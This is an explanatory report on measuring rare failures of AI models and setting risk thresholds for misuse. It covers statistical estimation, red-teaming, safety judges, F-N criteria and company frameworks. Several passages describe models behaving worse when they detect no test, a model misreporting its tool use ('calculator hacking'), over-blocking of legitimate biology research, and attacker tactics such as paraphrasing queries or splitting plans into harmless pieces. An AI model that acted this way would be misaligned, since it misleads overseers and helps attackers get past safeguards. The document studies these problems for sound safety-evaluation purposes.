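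Developers often test an AI agent on a long task in stages, starting each trial from a prepared position. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that failed all ten trials at each of four stages. At 97.5 per cent confidence, these results are still compatible with a success rate of about 9 per cent at every stage, or a 1 in 17,000 chance of completing all four without a failure. If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, its chance of finishing the task stays below 1 per cent for up to 169 attempts at individual stages. If it keeps its progress after a failure, the same guarantee covers only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent does no better in real use than it did from the prepared positions, and the tests can't establish whether that is true.

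### Failures of very different severity

An attack success rate counts every failure equally, regardless of how much harm it does. Suppose model A fails often but does little harm each time, while model B fails rarely but does great harm when it does. The figures below are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Average harm per failure | $100 | $10 million |
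| Expected failures in 3,000 tests | 30 | 0.03 |
| Expected failures in a million queries | 10,000 | 10 |
| Expected harm from a million queries | $1 million | $100 million |

Model B's expected harm is a hundred times as high, but it has a 97 per cent chance of passing all 3,000 tests, so a comparison of success rates would almost certainly rank it as safer. If the harm per failure is heavy-tailed, even the ten failures in a million queries would give a poor estimate of the $10 million average.

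In severity-weighted testing, testers sort possible failures into classes by severity, estimate a failure rate for each class, and multiply that rate by the class's average harm. The number of tests must grow with severity. To show with 95 per cent confidence that expected harm is below $1 per query, testers need 300 tests without a failure if a failure costs $100, but 30 million if it costs $10 million.

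Moving tests from one class to another doesn't help much. If testers split 3,000 tests evenly between the two classes and see no failures, the limit on expected harm from the severe class is $20,000 per query. Giving that class all 3,000 tests lowers the limit only to $10,000.

Grading failures by severity can still reveal problems that a count would miss. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades the actions of tool-using AI agents on a scale that starts at level 0, for no harmful action. One defence reduced the attack success rate to zero, but one episode (2 per cent of the total) still reached level 4 because the agent did the harm through a different channel. Without any defence, the attack success rate for GPT-4o mini was 48 per cent, but 62 per cent of its episodes reached level 4 or higher. The levels only rank harm, so they don't give an expected loss.

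### Extrapolating from the worst queries

A model that refuses a query once may still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a harmful answer the next time. Testers learn more by measuring this chance, called the elicitation probability, than by sampling one answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the highest elicitation probabilities in a small set of queries to forecast the highest one in a much larger set.

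They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

with natural logarithms. A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, 1 in 100 has −1.53, and 1 in 2 has 0.37. Unlike a probability, the score has no upper limit, which makes it easier to extrapolate.

Extreme value theory describes how the largest of many independent values behaves. Jones and colleagues assume that the highest scores follow a Gumbel distribution, one of three types the theory allows. Under this assumption, the logarithm of the share of queries that score above ψ falls in a straight line as ψ rises. They fit this line to the ten highest test scores by least squares. They then extend it to find the score that only one query in, for example, 100,000 would exceed, and convert that score back into a probability.

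The straight line implies that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p for the worst query by the same factor. Suppose the elicitation probability is 1 in 1,000,000 for the worst of 100 queries and 1 in 10,000 for the worst of 1,000. Then −log p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, and the method assumes that it will fall by another third with each further tenfold increase.

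| Number of queries | −log p | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.7 | 1 in 15 |

The forecast is sensitive to small errors in the test. If the worst of the 1,000 queries had a probability of 1 in 20,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for a million queries would be 1 in 38 instead of 1 in 15.

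To test the method, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics and had a model write 100,000 queries on each. They made forecasts from small samples and compared them with the worst query in much larger samples. When they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, 86 per cent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler baseline that fitted a lognormal distribution to −log p for all the queries. The baseline probably did worse because it relied on ordinary queries to predict extreme ones. A developer who relies on a forecast that is too low could conclude that a dangerous model is safe.

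Across all sample sizes, the forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold, compared with 2.4 for the baseline. About 72 per cent were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of these misses involved tiny probabilities, for which even a thousandfold error may hardly matter. But a developer can't tell beforehand which forecasts will miss, because the method provides no error bars.

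Most of the tests also measured only the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but ignores every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled many answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that indicated harmful information. The method's estimate for the worst query was off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, so it may work at least as well on more realistic outputs, but this test covered only 10,000 queries per topic.

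Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold it is further down. The comparison also illustrates the risk of extrapolating, because many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops abruptly, and nobody could predict it from measurements near the surface. The experiments extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would take six.

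### Importance sampling

Jones and colleagues mostly avoided repeated sampling because it takes a lot of compute. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found a way to do it with less. To show how much checking a single answer can miss, they first sent 313 plainly harmful queries to five models. They took one "greedy" answer to each query, in which the model always picks the most likely next word, and then drew 10,000 random answers to each.

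| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy answer | Queries with a harmful answer among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column counts a query if even one of its 10,000 answers was harmful, so the 74 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B is a share of queries, not of answers. These are small open models, so the figures don't describe today's leading systems. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) also reports failures in every repeatedly sampled configuration, including about 5.5 per cent of answers at the setting meant to remove randomness.

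Importance sampling makes rare harmful outputs easier to measure. Testers sample from a variant of the model that produces harmful outputs more often. To correct for the difference, they weight each harmful output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the variant, and count harmless outputs as zero. The average of these values over all outputs estimates the original model's elicitation probability.

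Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the variant gives the same answer half the time. Each harmful answer has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 500 samples from the variant, about 250 will be harmful, so the estimated rate is 250 × 0.0002/500 = 0.0001, which matches the original model's rate. By contrast, 500 samples from the original model would have a 95 per cent chance of containing no harmful answer.

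Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against brute-force sampling and found that their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples for the same accuracy. It could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

The method works badly if the variant fails in different ways from the original. Suppose half of the original model's harmful answers are of a kind that the variant writes only once in 10,000 tries. A set of 500 samples will contain none of them about 95 per cent of the time, and the estimate will then be half the true value. When one appears, its weight is so large that the estimate is more than ten times the true value. The estimates are right on average, but most are too low, just as most short records understate a heavy-tailed loss. Angell and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping the variant close to the original.

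These methods also need access to the model's internal workings, which outside testers rarely have for commercial systems. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) artificially raise the failure rate, measure the raised rate, and extrapolate back to the original model. Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements, and about 1,000 labelled runs were enough to estimate rates as low as 1 in 100,000. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, without an unsafe variant, and direct more of their sampling to half-written answers that seem likely to turn harmful.

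### Sequential sampling

Sequential sampling breaks one small probability into several larger ones. For example, a 1 in 10,000 chance can be split into four steps, each with a 1 in 10 chance. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) introduces RareTrap, a tool that does this for models that can be tested only by sending prompts and reading the replies.

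RareTrap starts with 1,000 random prompts and scores each response for severity. It keeps the 100 prompts with the worst responses and generates variations on them, accepting only those whose responses are at least as bad. It repeats this step until enough responses pass the target severity. To estimate the probability that a random prompt produces a response past the target, it takes the share of the final set that passes and multiplies it by one tenth for each completed step.

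Eshra and colleagues measured runaway length and repetition rather than harmful help. These failures can waste a company's money, and an attacker could trigger them on purpose, but they are much less serious than the gravest forms of misuse. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a medium reasoning setting, the target was a response of at least 6,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The cut-off for the longest tenth of responses rose over three successive sets, from 492 tokens to 1,022 and then to 2,243. In the last set, 23.3 per cent of responses reached 6,000 tokens, so the estimated probability was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233, or about 1 in 4,300. This estimate took 3,700 queries. The same number of random queries would have had a 42 per cent chance of finding no response that long.

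A version for misuse would be harder to build. A 2,000-token response is closer to 6,000 tokens than a 500-token response is, so the tool can keep the prompts that produce longer responses. But a refusal looks much the same whether the query would succeed once in 100 tries or never. Testers would need a score that measures progress towards a harmful answer before one appears. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar stepwise method that uses the model's internal activity, which may provide such a score but again requires access that outsiders lack.

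RareTrap's estimates also depend heavily on how it generates the random prompts. When Eshra and colleagues changed the generator but kept the same models, some estimates changed by up to a factor of a hundred. They therefore present the results as a way to compare models under fixed conditions, not as rates to expect in real use. The estimates agreed well with direct sampling in the four settings they checked, but they have not validated the method for much rarer events.

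### Do test queries resemble real ones?

An estimate from one set of queries applies to real use only if people send similar queries. Kaur compared two popular test sets with 9,089 real conversations and found that the test prompts were three times as similar to one another as to the real ones. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because most of the real users weren't trying to do harm. Judging how well the test prompts represent misuse requires comparing them with real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of those.

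Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour. It labelled at least 98.9 per cent of the records from standard evaluations as tests, but only 5.4 per cent of those from real use. This doesn't prove that the model behaves better in tests, but the failure rate in such a test may be lower than in real use.

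Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried to solve both problems by replaying real conversations. They took past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, deleted the old model's last reply, and had the new model write its own. An automated judge then counted the bad replies. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1 per cent of these replays as tests, about the same share as for real use.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations and tracked 20 kinds of bad behaviour, from disallowed sexual content to lying about the use of tools. After each release, it compared the forecast rates with the actual ones. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. When a rate changed by at least half between models, the forecasts got the direction right 84 per cent of the time.

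The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the live system, which they expect to fix. Overall, the method was no more accurate than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, because many rates had hardly changed.

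Replaying conversations, like any other sampling method, can miss rare catastrophic misuse. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and recommends using it alongside red-teaming, not as a replacement. The sample also left out temporary chats, business accounts, API use, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. People planning a serious crime may be especially likely to fall into these excluded groups, so a low rate of misuse in the sample is weak evidence about what they do.

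### Attackers who adapt

The rule of three and the forecasts by Jones and colleagues both assume that future queries come from the same source as the test queries, but attackers look for queries that work. If one query in a million makes the model fail half the time and people choose queries at random, the failure rate is 1 in 2 million. If someone finds that query and posts it online, the failure rate for people who copy it is 1 in 2, even though the model hasn't changed.

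Even an attacker with no special skill can keep trying. A query with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success has a 63 per cent chance of working at least once in 10,000 attempts, unless the company notices and blocks the account.

Rewording queries can also help testers find rare failures. Angell and colleagues had a model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 harmful queries, without trying to make them more effective. The probability of a harmful answer often shifted by several orders of magnitude. In one case, Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer rose from 5 in a trillion for the original query to 1.5 in 1,000 for the paraphrase most likely to elicit one. Direct sampling could detect failures at the higher rate but not at the lower one, so a tester who tried only the original query would have had no reason to worry.

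Angell and colleagues accurately predicted the worst risk among 70 per cent of the paraphrases using the other 30 per cent. But they split the paraphrases at random, so nearly every original query had versions in both groups. Predicting the effect of a new attack method would be a much harder test.

Red-teamers can also search for the worst queries, by hand or with software. This imitates a determined attacker better than random sampling does, and a failure they find is real however rare it would be among random queries. However, searching only for successful attacks doesn't show how often ordinary users or less skilled attackers would come across these failures. A search that finds nothing may also have covered the wrong queries. Developers therefore need random sampling to estimate the failure rate and a search to test whether a determined person can get past the safeguards.

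### When the judge is wrong

Testers can't read millions of answers, so they usually rely on software to decide which are harmful. Wan and colleagues gave eight automated judges the same 1,040 answers from two older models, Llama-2 and Llama-3. The attack success rate ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 per cent, depending on the judge and the model. One judge rated Llama-2 more than twice as vulnerable as Llama-3, another rated Llama-3 more than twice as vulnerable as Llama-2, and a human annotator found little difference.

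If a judge misses failures, the rule of three gives a weaker bound. One of the eight judges missed 21 of the 48 answers that the annotator considered harmful. With that judge, 3,000 tests with no detected failures would put the upper bound on the true failure rate at about 1 in 560 instead of 1 in 1,000.

False alarms cause more trouble when failures are rare. Another judge wrongly flagged 20 of the 992 answers that the annotator considered harmless, or about 2 per cent. At that rate, if a model produced ten harmful answers in a million, the judge would also flag about 20,000 harmless ones. Importance sampling and sequential sampling don't remove the problem, because they concentrate on whatever the judge scores as harmful, including its mistakes. Human reviewers need to check a sample of the flagged answers, though they can be wrong too. Wan and colleagues relied on a single annotator, who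 sometimes couldn't tell whether a claim was true.

### From harmful output to harm

Judges also disagree about what counts as a successful attack. Some count any answer that isn't a refusal, while others count only answers that could plausibly cause harm. The annotator in the study by Wan and colleagues counted instructions for weapons or hacking even if they wouldn't work, but counted fake news only if someone might believe it. An attack success rate can therefore include many answers that wouldn't help anyone cause harm.

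Even accurate advice does no damage until someone with the necessary skill and resources acts on it. Sampling outputs can't measure whether people could use the advice, so developers also need trials with people, such as the one by Hong and colleagues.

These estimates can also understate the risk. An attacker may split a plan into many small questions, each with a harmless answer, and assemble the answers outside the chat. Most of these estimators score each response separately, so they would record no failure.

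## How should thresholds be set if harm is heavy-tailed?

Developers and governments use thresholds to decide when an AI model needs more safeguards or is too dangerous to release. A capability threshold is defined by an ability, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon. A risk threshold is defined by a probability and a size of harm. AI companies rely almost entirely on capability thresholds, while the laws of California and New York specify one size of harm and no probability. A single size is a poor guide when harm is heavy-tailed, because two models that lead to the same number of attacks above that size may lead to very different numbers of catastrophes.

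### From acceptable risk to a capability limit

Many other industries use risk thresholds. In US aviation, a failure that prevents a plane from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Many regulators require operators to keep reducing risks that fall between two such limits until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

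In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue that AI needs risk thresholds because a model's abilities are only a proxy for harm. A model with a dangerous ability may do little damage if attackers can't get access to it or if defences are strong. Risk thresholds also express the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same units, so a company can divide its safety effort sensibly between them. Setting a threshold in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, once a model is ready, that whatever risk the model poses is acceptable.

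But estimates of AI risk are unreliable, much more so than tests of ability. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that the company or regulator first set a risk threshold, then use a risk model to find the level of ability at which risk would exceed it, and then base release decisions mainly on that level. They think the risk threshold should inform these decisions but not determine them, at least until risk estimates improve.

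Heavy tails make the second step difficult because one risk threshold can imply very different capability thresholds, depending on the tail. Suppose a regulator allowed a model to add no more than 1,000 expected deaths a year from deliberate epidemics. If an epidemic kills 0.4 million people on average, the model could raise the yearly chance of one by up to 0.25 percentage points, about 30 per cent of the increase in Righetti's scenario. If an epidemic kills 20 million on average, the limit falls to 0.005 percentage points, or 0.6 per cent of that increase.

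### What the company frameworks contain

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best policy scored 34 per cent and the median was 18 per cent. No company stated how much risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. Nor did any set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them. (The grades cover what companies promise in writing, which may differ from what they do.)

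Two companies did specify amounts of harm. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's figures for misuse were more than 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Stelling and colleagues note that OpenAI did not make clear what probability of severe harm it would accept.

The wording that Anterola and colleagues collected in mid-2026 still contains no probabilities. The table summarises each company's lower threshold for biological misuse.

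| Company | Ability that triggers the threshold | Size of harm | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make and use a weapon | "Catastrophic" | None |
| Google DeepMind | Gives uplift to attackers with low to medium resources | "Severe scale" | None |
| OpenAI | Gives novices meaningful help with known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | None | None |

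Google DeepMind comes closest to setting a risk threshold, because its wording refers to "additional expected harm". But it gives no figure for that harm, so outsiders can't tell whether a model has exceeded the threshold. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have thresholds for cyberattacks, while Anthropic dropped the category from its policy in February 2026.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) observes that AI safety practices often don't match established risk management. In the standard process, an organisation chooses its criteria for acceptable risk before it analyses the risk. AI companies have mostly chosen which abilities to test for without publishing the criteria behind them.

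### A limit for every size of harm

Regulators of hazardous industries often set limits for several sizes of harm at once by drawing a frequency-number (F-N) line on a graph with logarithmic axes. For each number of deaths N, the line gives the highest acceptable yearly frequency F of events that kill at least N people. A plant meets the criterion if its exceedance curve, measured in deaths and plotted on the same graph, stays below the line everywhere.

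Regulators disagree widely about how much risk is acceptable. For events that kill 1,000 people, a survey cited by Koessler and colleagues found acceptable frequencies from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. Britain's limits for transporting dangerous substances allowed the highest frequency, and Switzerland's limits for fixed installations and tunnels were 100,000 times stricter.

The slope of the line matters as much as its height. A straight F-N line has the form

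F_max(N) = C × N^(−b)

where C sets the height and b the slope. With b = 1, events ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare. Each tenfold range of deaths may then contribute equally to expected deaths. With b = 2, events ten times as deadly must be a hundred times as rare, which reflects a special aversion to large disasters.

Suppose harmful events follow a power law with tail exponent a, and λ events a year reach the tail start x_min. The frequency of events with at least N deaths is

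F(N) = λ × (N / x_min)^(−a)

Dividing this by the limit gives

F(N) / F_max(N) = (λ × x_min^a / C) × N^(b − a)

If a is smaller than b, the last term grows without bound as N grows. The harm curve therefore crosses the line at some number of deaths, however small λ is, unless harm is capped below that number. Reducing the number of attacks moves the crossing to a higher death toll but can't remove it. If a is larger than b, the term shrinks as N grows, so a curve that starts below the line stays below it.

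The next table shows where the crossing falls when the tail starts at ten deaths. The first column gives the frequency of attacks with at least ten deaths as a share of the limit at that size. Both exponents are based on older harms. The first, 1.4, is close to the figure for terrorist attacks. The second, 0.74, comes from cyber incidents and describes numbers of victim organisations, not deaths.

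| Frequency at ten deaths | a = 0.74, b = 1 | a = 0.74, b = 2 | a = 1.4, b = 1 | a = 1.4, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 of the limit | 70,000 deaths | 62 | no crossing | 460 |
| 1/100 of the limit | 490 million | 390 | no crossing | 22,000 |
| 1/1,000 of the limit | more than the world's population | 2,400 | no crossing | 1 million |

With a = 0.74 and a slope of 2, making attacks ten times rarer raises the death toll above which their frequency exceeds the limit only from 62 to 390. With a = 1.4 and a slope of 1, the frequency falls faster than the limit as the death toll rises, so a regulator who finds that the frequency is within the limit at ten deaths doesn't need to check larger attacks separately.

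The required level of safety depends on the cap, which is the largest number of people an attack could kill. With a = 1.4, a slope of 2 and a cap of 10,000 deaths, attacks stay within the limit at every size if their frequency at ten deaths is 1/63 of the limit. If an attack could kill everyone alive, that frequency would have to be about 1/220,000 of the limit. A chemical plant has a natural cap because only so many people live nearby, and US nuclear regulators assess the risk to society within 50 miles of a plant. Koessler and colleagues point out that AI companies serve the whole world, so their thresholds may need to cover harm anywhere.

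The result doesn't depend on an exact power law. A lognormal eventually falls below any F-N line, but it can first exceed it over a wide range of death tolls. Suppose the lognormal has a median of 10 deaths and a standard deviation of 2 for the natural logarithm, and its frequency at ten deaths is again 1/100 of the limit. With a slope of 2, the curve exceeds the limit from about 380 deaths to about 850,000. A regulator should therefore state the largest death toll the criterion covers and check the whole range, because meeting the limit at ten deaths is little evidence that larger events meet it too.

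Existing industrial limits would be extremely strict if applied to AI misuse. In Clauset and Woodard's terrorism record, about 25 attacks a year killed at least ten people. With a = 1.4, an attack that kills at least 1,000 should happen about once in 25 years. A model that made all these attacks 1 per cent more frequent would add about four attacks of that size every 10,000 years, which is four times the frequency that Britain calls unacceptable for dangerous transport. To meet that limit, a developer would have to show that uplift was below 0.25 per cent. The trial by Hong and colleagues could not rule out either a 26 per cent fall in novices' success or a rise of more than 160 per cent. The comparison is harsh because it applies a limit for one activity in one country to terrorism worldwide, but it illustrates why companies test models' abilities instead.

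### Laws that name one size of harm

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI developers to manage catastrophic risks. According to Anterola and colleagues, both laws define these as risks of materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Under California's law, the harm must come from a single incident.

This definition covers very different levels of danger. Among attacks that kill at least 50 people, 0.16 per cent kill at least 5,000 if a = 1.4, compared with 3.3 per cent if a = 0.74. If no attack can kill more than a million people, the average toll is about 170 deaths in the first case and 1,700 in the second. A developer who reported a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe, as the law defines it, could be describing either case.

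Raising the line doesn't solve the problem, because the same uncertainty applies above the new one. It also means fewer events count, and how many fewer depends on a. If OpenAI's "thousands" is taken as 2,000 deaths, about 1 in 175 of the attacks above the legal line would count as severe if a = 1.4, and about 1 in 15 if a = 0.74.

Lawmakers could instead ask developers for probabilities at several sizes, such as 50, 5,000 and 500,000 deaths, which would show what they assume about the tail. For example, a developer who put the yearly chance at 1 in 1,000 for 50 deaths and 1 in 30,000 for 5,000 deaths would be assuming that a is about 0.74 over that range. If the tail continued the same way, the chance of 500,000 deaths would be about 1 in 900,000. A developer who gave a much lower figure would need to explain why, for example by pointing to a cap on the harm.

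The European Union has relied less on a fixed size of harm. Its AI Act calls for measures that account for a risk's severity and probability. The second draft of the accompanying Code of Practice, from December 2024, asked developers to describe when they would stop because they could not keep risk "below an unacceptable level". This passage, quoted in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), leaves the developer to decide what level is unacceptable. That flexibility suits a field with little data, but two developers could set limits a thousandfold apart and both comply.

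Enforcement is also weak where companies write their own limits. Anterola and colleagues note that SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, not for missing a common standard, and Stelling and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1 million per violation. If a developer's framework sets no limit on the probability of harm, the developer can't violate it by accepting too high a probability.

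### A common floor for all developers

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed a minimum standard that all developers would share. They used two models from April 2026 to show why it is needed. GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in two of ten attempts. OpenAI classified it as "High" risk for cyberattacks and introduced extra safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so any precautions were at the company's discretion.

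The proposal would require stronger safeguards once a model could complete the whole simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. Testers would fix the number of attempts in advance and give the model 100 million tokens per attempt. The token budget matters because models succeed more often with more tokens, and testers have not found a point where the success rate levels off. The proposal would also set triggers for models that can find unknown software flaws on their own or break into well-defended targets.

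Anterola and colleagues didn't want one lucky attempt to decide the result, so their rule requires the lower end of an exact confidence interval to be above zero. But a single success is always enough to meet this requirement. With one success in ten attempts, a 95 per cent interval starts at about 0.25 per cent. The rule can also miss real ability, because a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has a 60 per cent chance of failing all ten attempts. A rule that the interval must start above 1 per cent would require two successes in ten, but it would miss even more such models. More attempts would reduce both kinds of error.

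They also estimated that, under their central assumptions, giving the public access to a model at the level of Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year in cyber losses. To bring this below $1 billion, a company would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5 per cent of what they would have under public release. Nearly three quarters of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing, fraudulent business emails and common malware, and the estimate doesn't include any help that AI gives to defenders. Even if defenders prevented all the added losses from these common attacks, $18 billion a year would remain.

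The $1 billion benchmark comes from the legal definition in SB 53, which applies it to a single incident, whereas this model adds up a year of mostly small crimes. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch. It matters because an expected yearly loss can't show whether the harm comes from many small thefts or one rare disaster, but an F-N line in dollars could. The proposed trigger is based on the test result, so it would still apply if the dollar estimates were wrong.

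They set no floor for biological weapons. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and observe that most tests measure the informational stages, while there is the least evidence on turning an agent into a weapon and spreading it. They also assign no values to the number of attempts or the deaths per attack. As a result, the method yields a threshold for the kind of misuse with the most data but not for biological weapons, which have the most dangerous tail.

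### Safety margins and early warnings

If a risk estimate may be wrong by a large factor, a cautious developer can act well before the estimate reaches the limit. Raman and colleagues recommend leaving such a margin, comparing each model to a suitable baseline, and setting out how likely harm of each severity may be. They advocate "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety, because they think governments and companies should prevent intolerable harm instead of reacting to it.

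If harm is heavy-tailed, the safety margin should grow with the size of the harm. With 25 events and an estimated a of 1.4, the upper end of the 95 per cent interval for an event's probability is 3.5 times the central estimate when the harm is 10 x_min, about 13 times at 100 x_min, and 44 times at 1,000 x_min. A uniform safety factor of ten would therefore be ample for moderate attacks but too small for the largest.

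Margins also need to allow for other developers. If ten companies each released a model that added half the acceptable risk, together they would add five times as much as society had agreed to accept. US regulators faced a version of this problem with rocket launches. They had a limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards, and replaced these with one limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three together. A limit on the total risk from AI would have to be shared out among developers. Some company policies instead let the developer relax its safeguards if a competitor has already released a similar model without them. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company could then justify recklessness by pointing to the others.

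Early-warning triggers let developers act on smaller changes that testers can measure. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes adding levels between Anthropic's two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, each linked to how far a model removes a specific bottleneck. It argues that Anthropic already strengthens protections before a model crosses the higher threshold, so the company should decide in advance what will prompt this. Such triggers suit heavy-tailed harm especially well because a change in the frequency of catastrophes could take decades to show up in the record, while a trial can reveal within weeks that novices have started to complete a step they used to fail.

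### The judgement on Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's decisions about CB-2, its higher capability threshold, show how hard it is to apply a threshold without numbers. In April 2026, CB-2 referred to significant help with weapons that could cause damages "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19". Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic conceded that many models already gave "significant help" in the literal sense, but said that a literal reading missed the real danger and that it expected to revise the wording.

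In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons. When it released Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic described CB-2 as the ability to replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of such weapons. It judged, "with some uncertainty", that this model also fell short.

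The new description is easier to test, because researchers can compare a model's work with an expert's. But it is less directly tied to risk, since it doesn't specify how much more likely a catastrophe becomes once models can replace the experts. A company also invites suspicion when it revises a threshold that its models are approaching, even if, as here, it announced months earlier that the wording was faulty. Koessler and colleagues wanted fixed limits to prevent that suspicion.

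In November, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. The main evidence, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), was an exercise in which teams used the model on difficult scientific problems for 16 hours. Graders estimated that the teams' work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants thought that without the model, the task would have been impossible in the time available. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

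Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what result would have changed it. The graders' estimate had risen by nearly 80 per cent, and Anthropic had not made clear whether a further doubling would be enough to change the decision. He also doubts that this approach will give warning of a sudden jump in ability. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* raises the related concern that the previous model's assessment relied on labour-intensive tests, and that the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May. Slow tests are a particular weakness when companies release new models every few months.

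The judgement may still be right. A feasibility score of 3 out of 10 is good evidence that the model can't yet replace an expert. But nobody has converted the result into a probability, so we can't tell from it how close the model came to an unacceptable risk.

### Do cautious thresholds block useful work?

The drawback of wide margins is that more models trigger safeguards, which also stop honest users. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent in August 2026 to reduce false alarms. This suggests that most of the earlier blocks had stopped harmless requests. The safeguards still blocked dual-use work such as virology and toxicology.

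The conflict between blocking misuse and allowing legitimate research is hardest to resolve for dual-use work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A filter that blocked research on toxins could block the next such drug. But skilled attackers can present a dangerous task as ordinary research, so a filter that allowed every request with a plausible explanation would let them through.

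However, a developer doesn't have to withhold a model from everyone when it crosses a threshold. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model released in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial work in biomedicine or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos. This preserves more of the model's benefits than withholding it would, though researchers outside recognised organisations may still lose out, and the safety of the approach depends on how well the developer checks applicants.

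### Do risk thresholds rest on invented probabilities?

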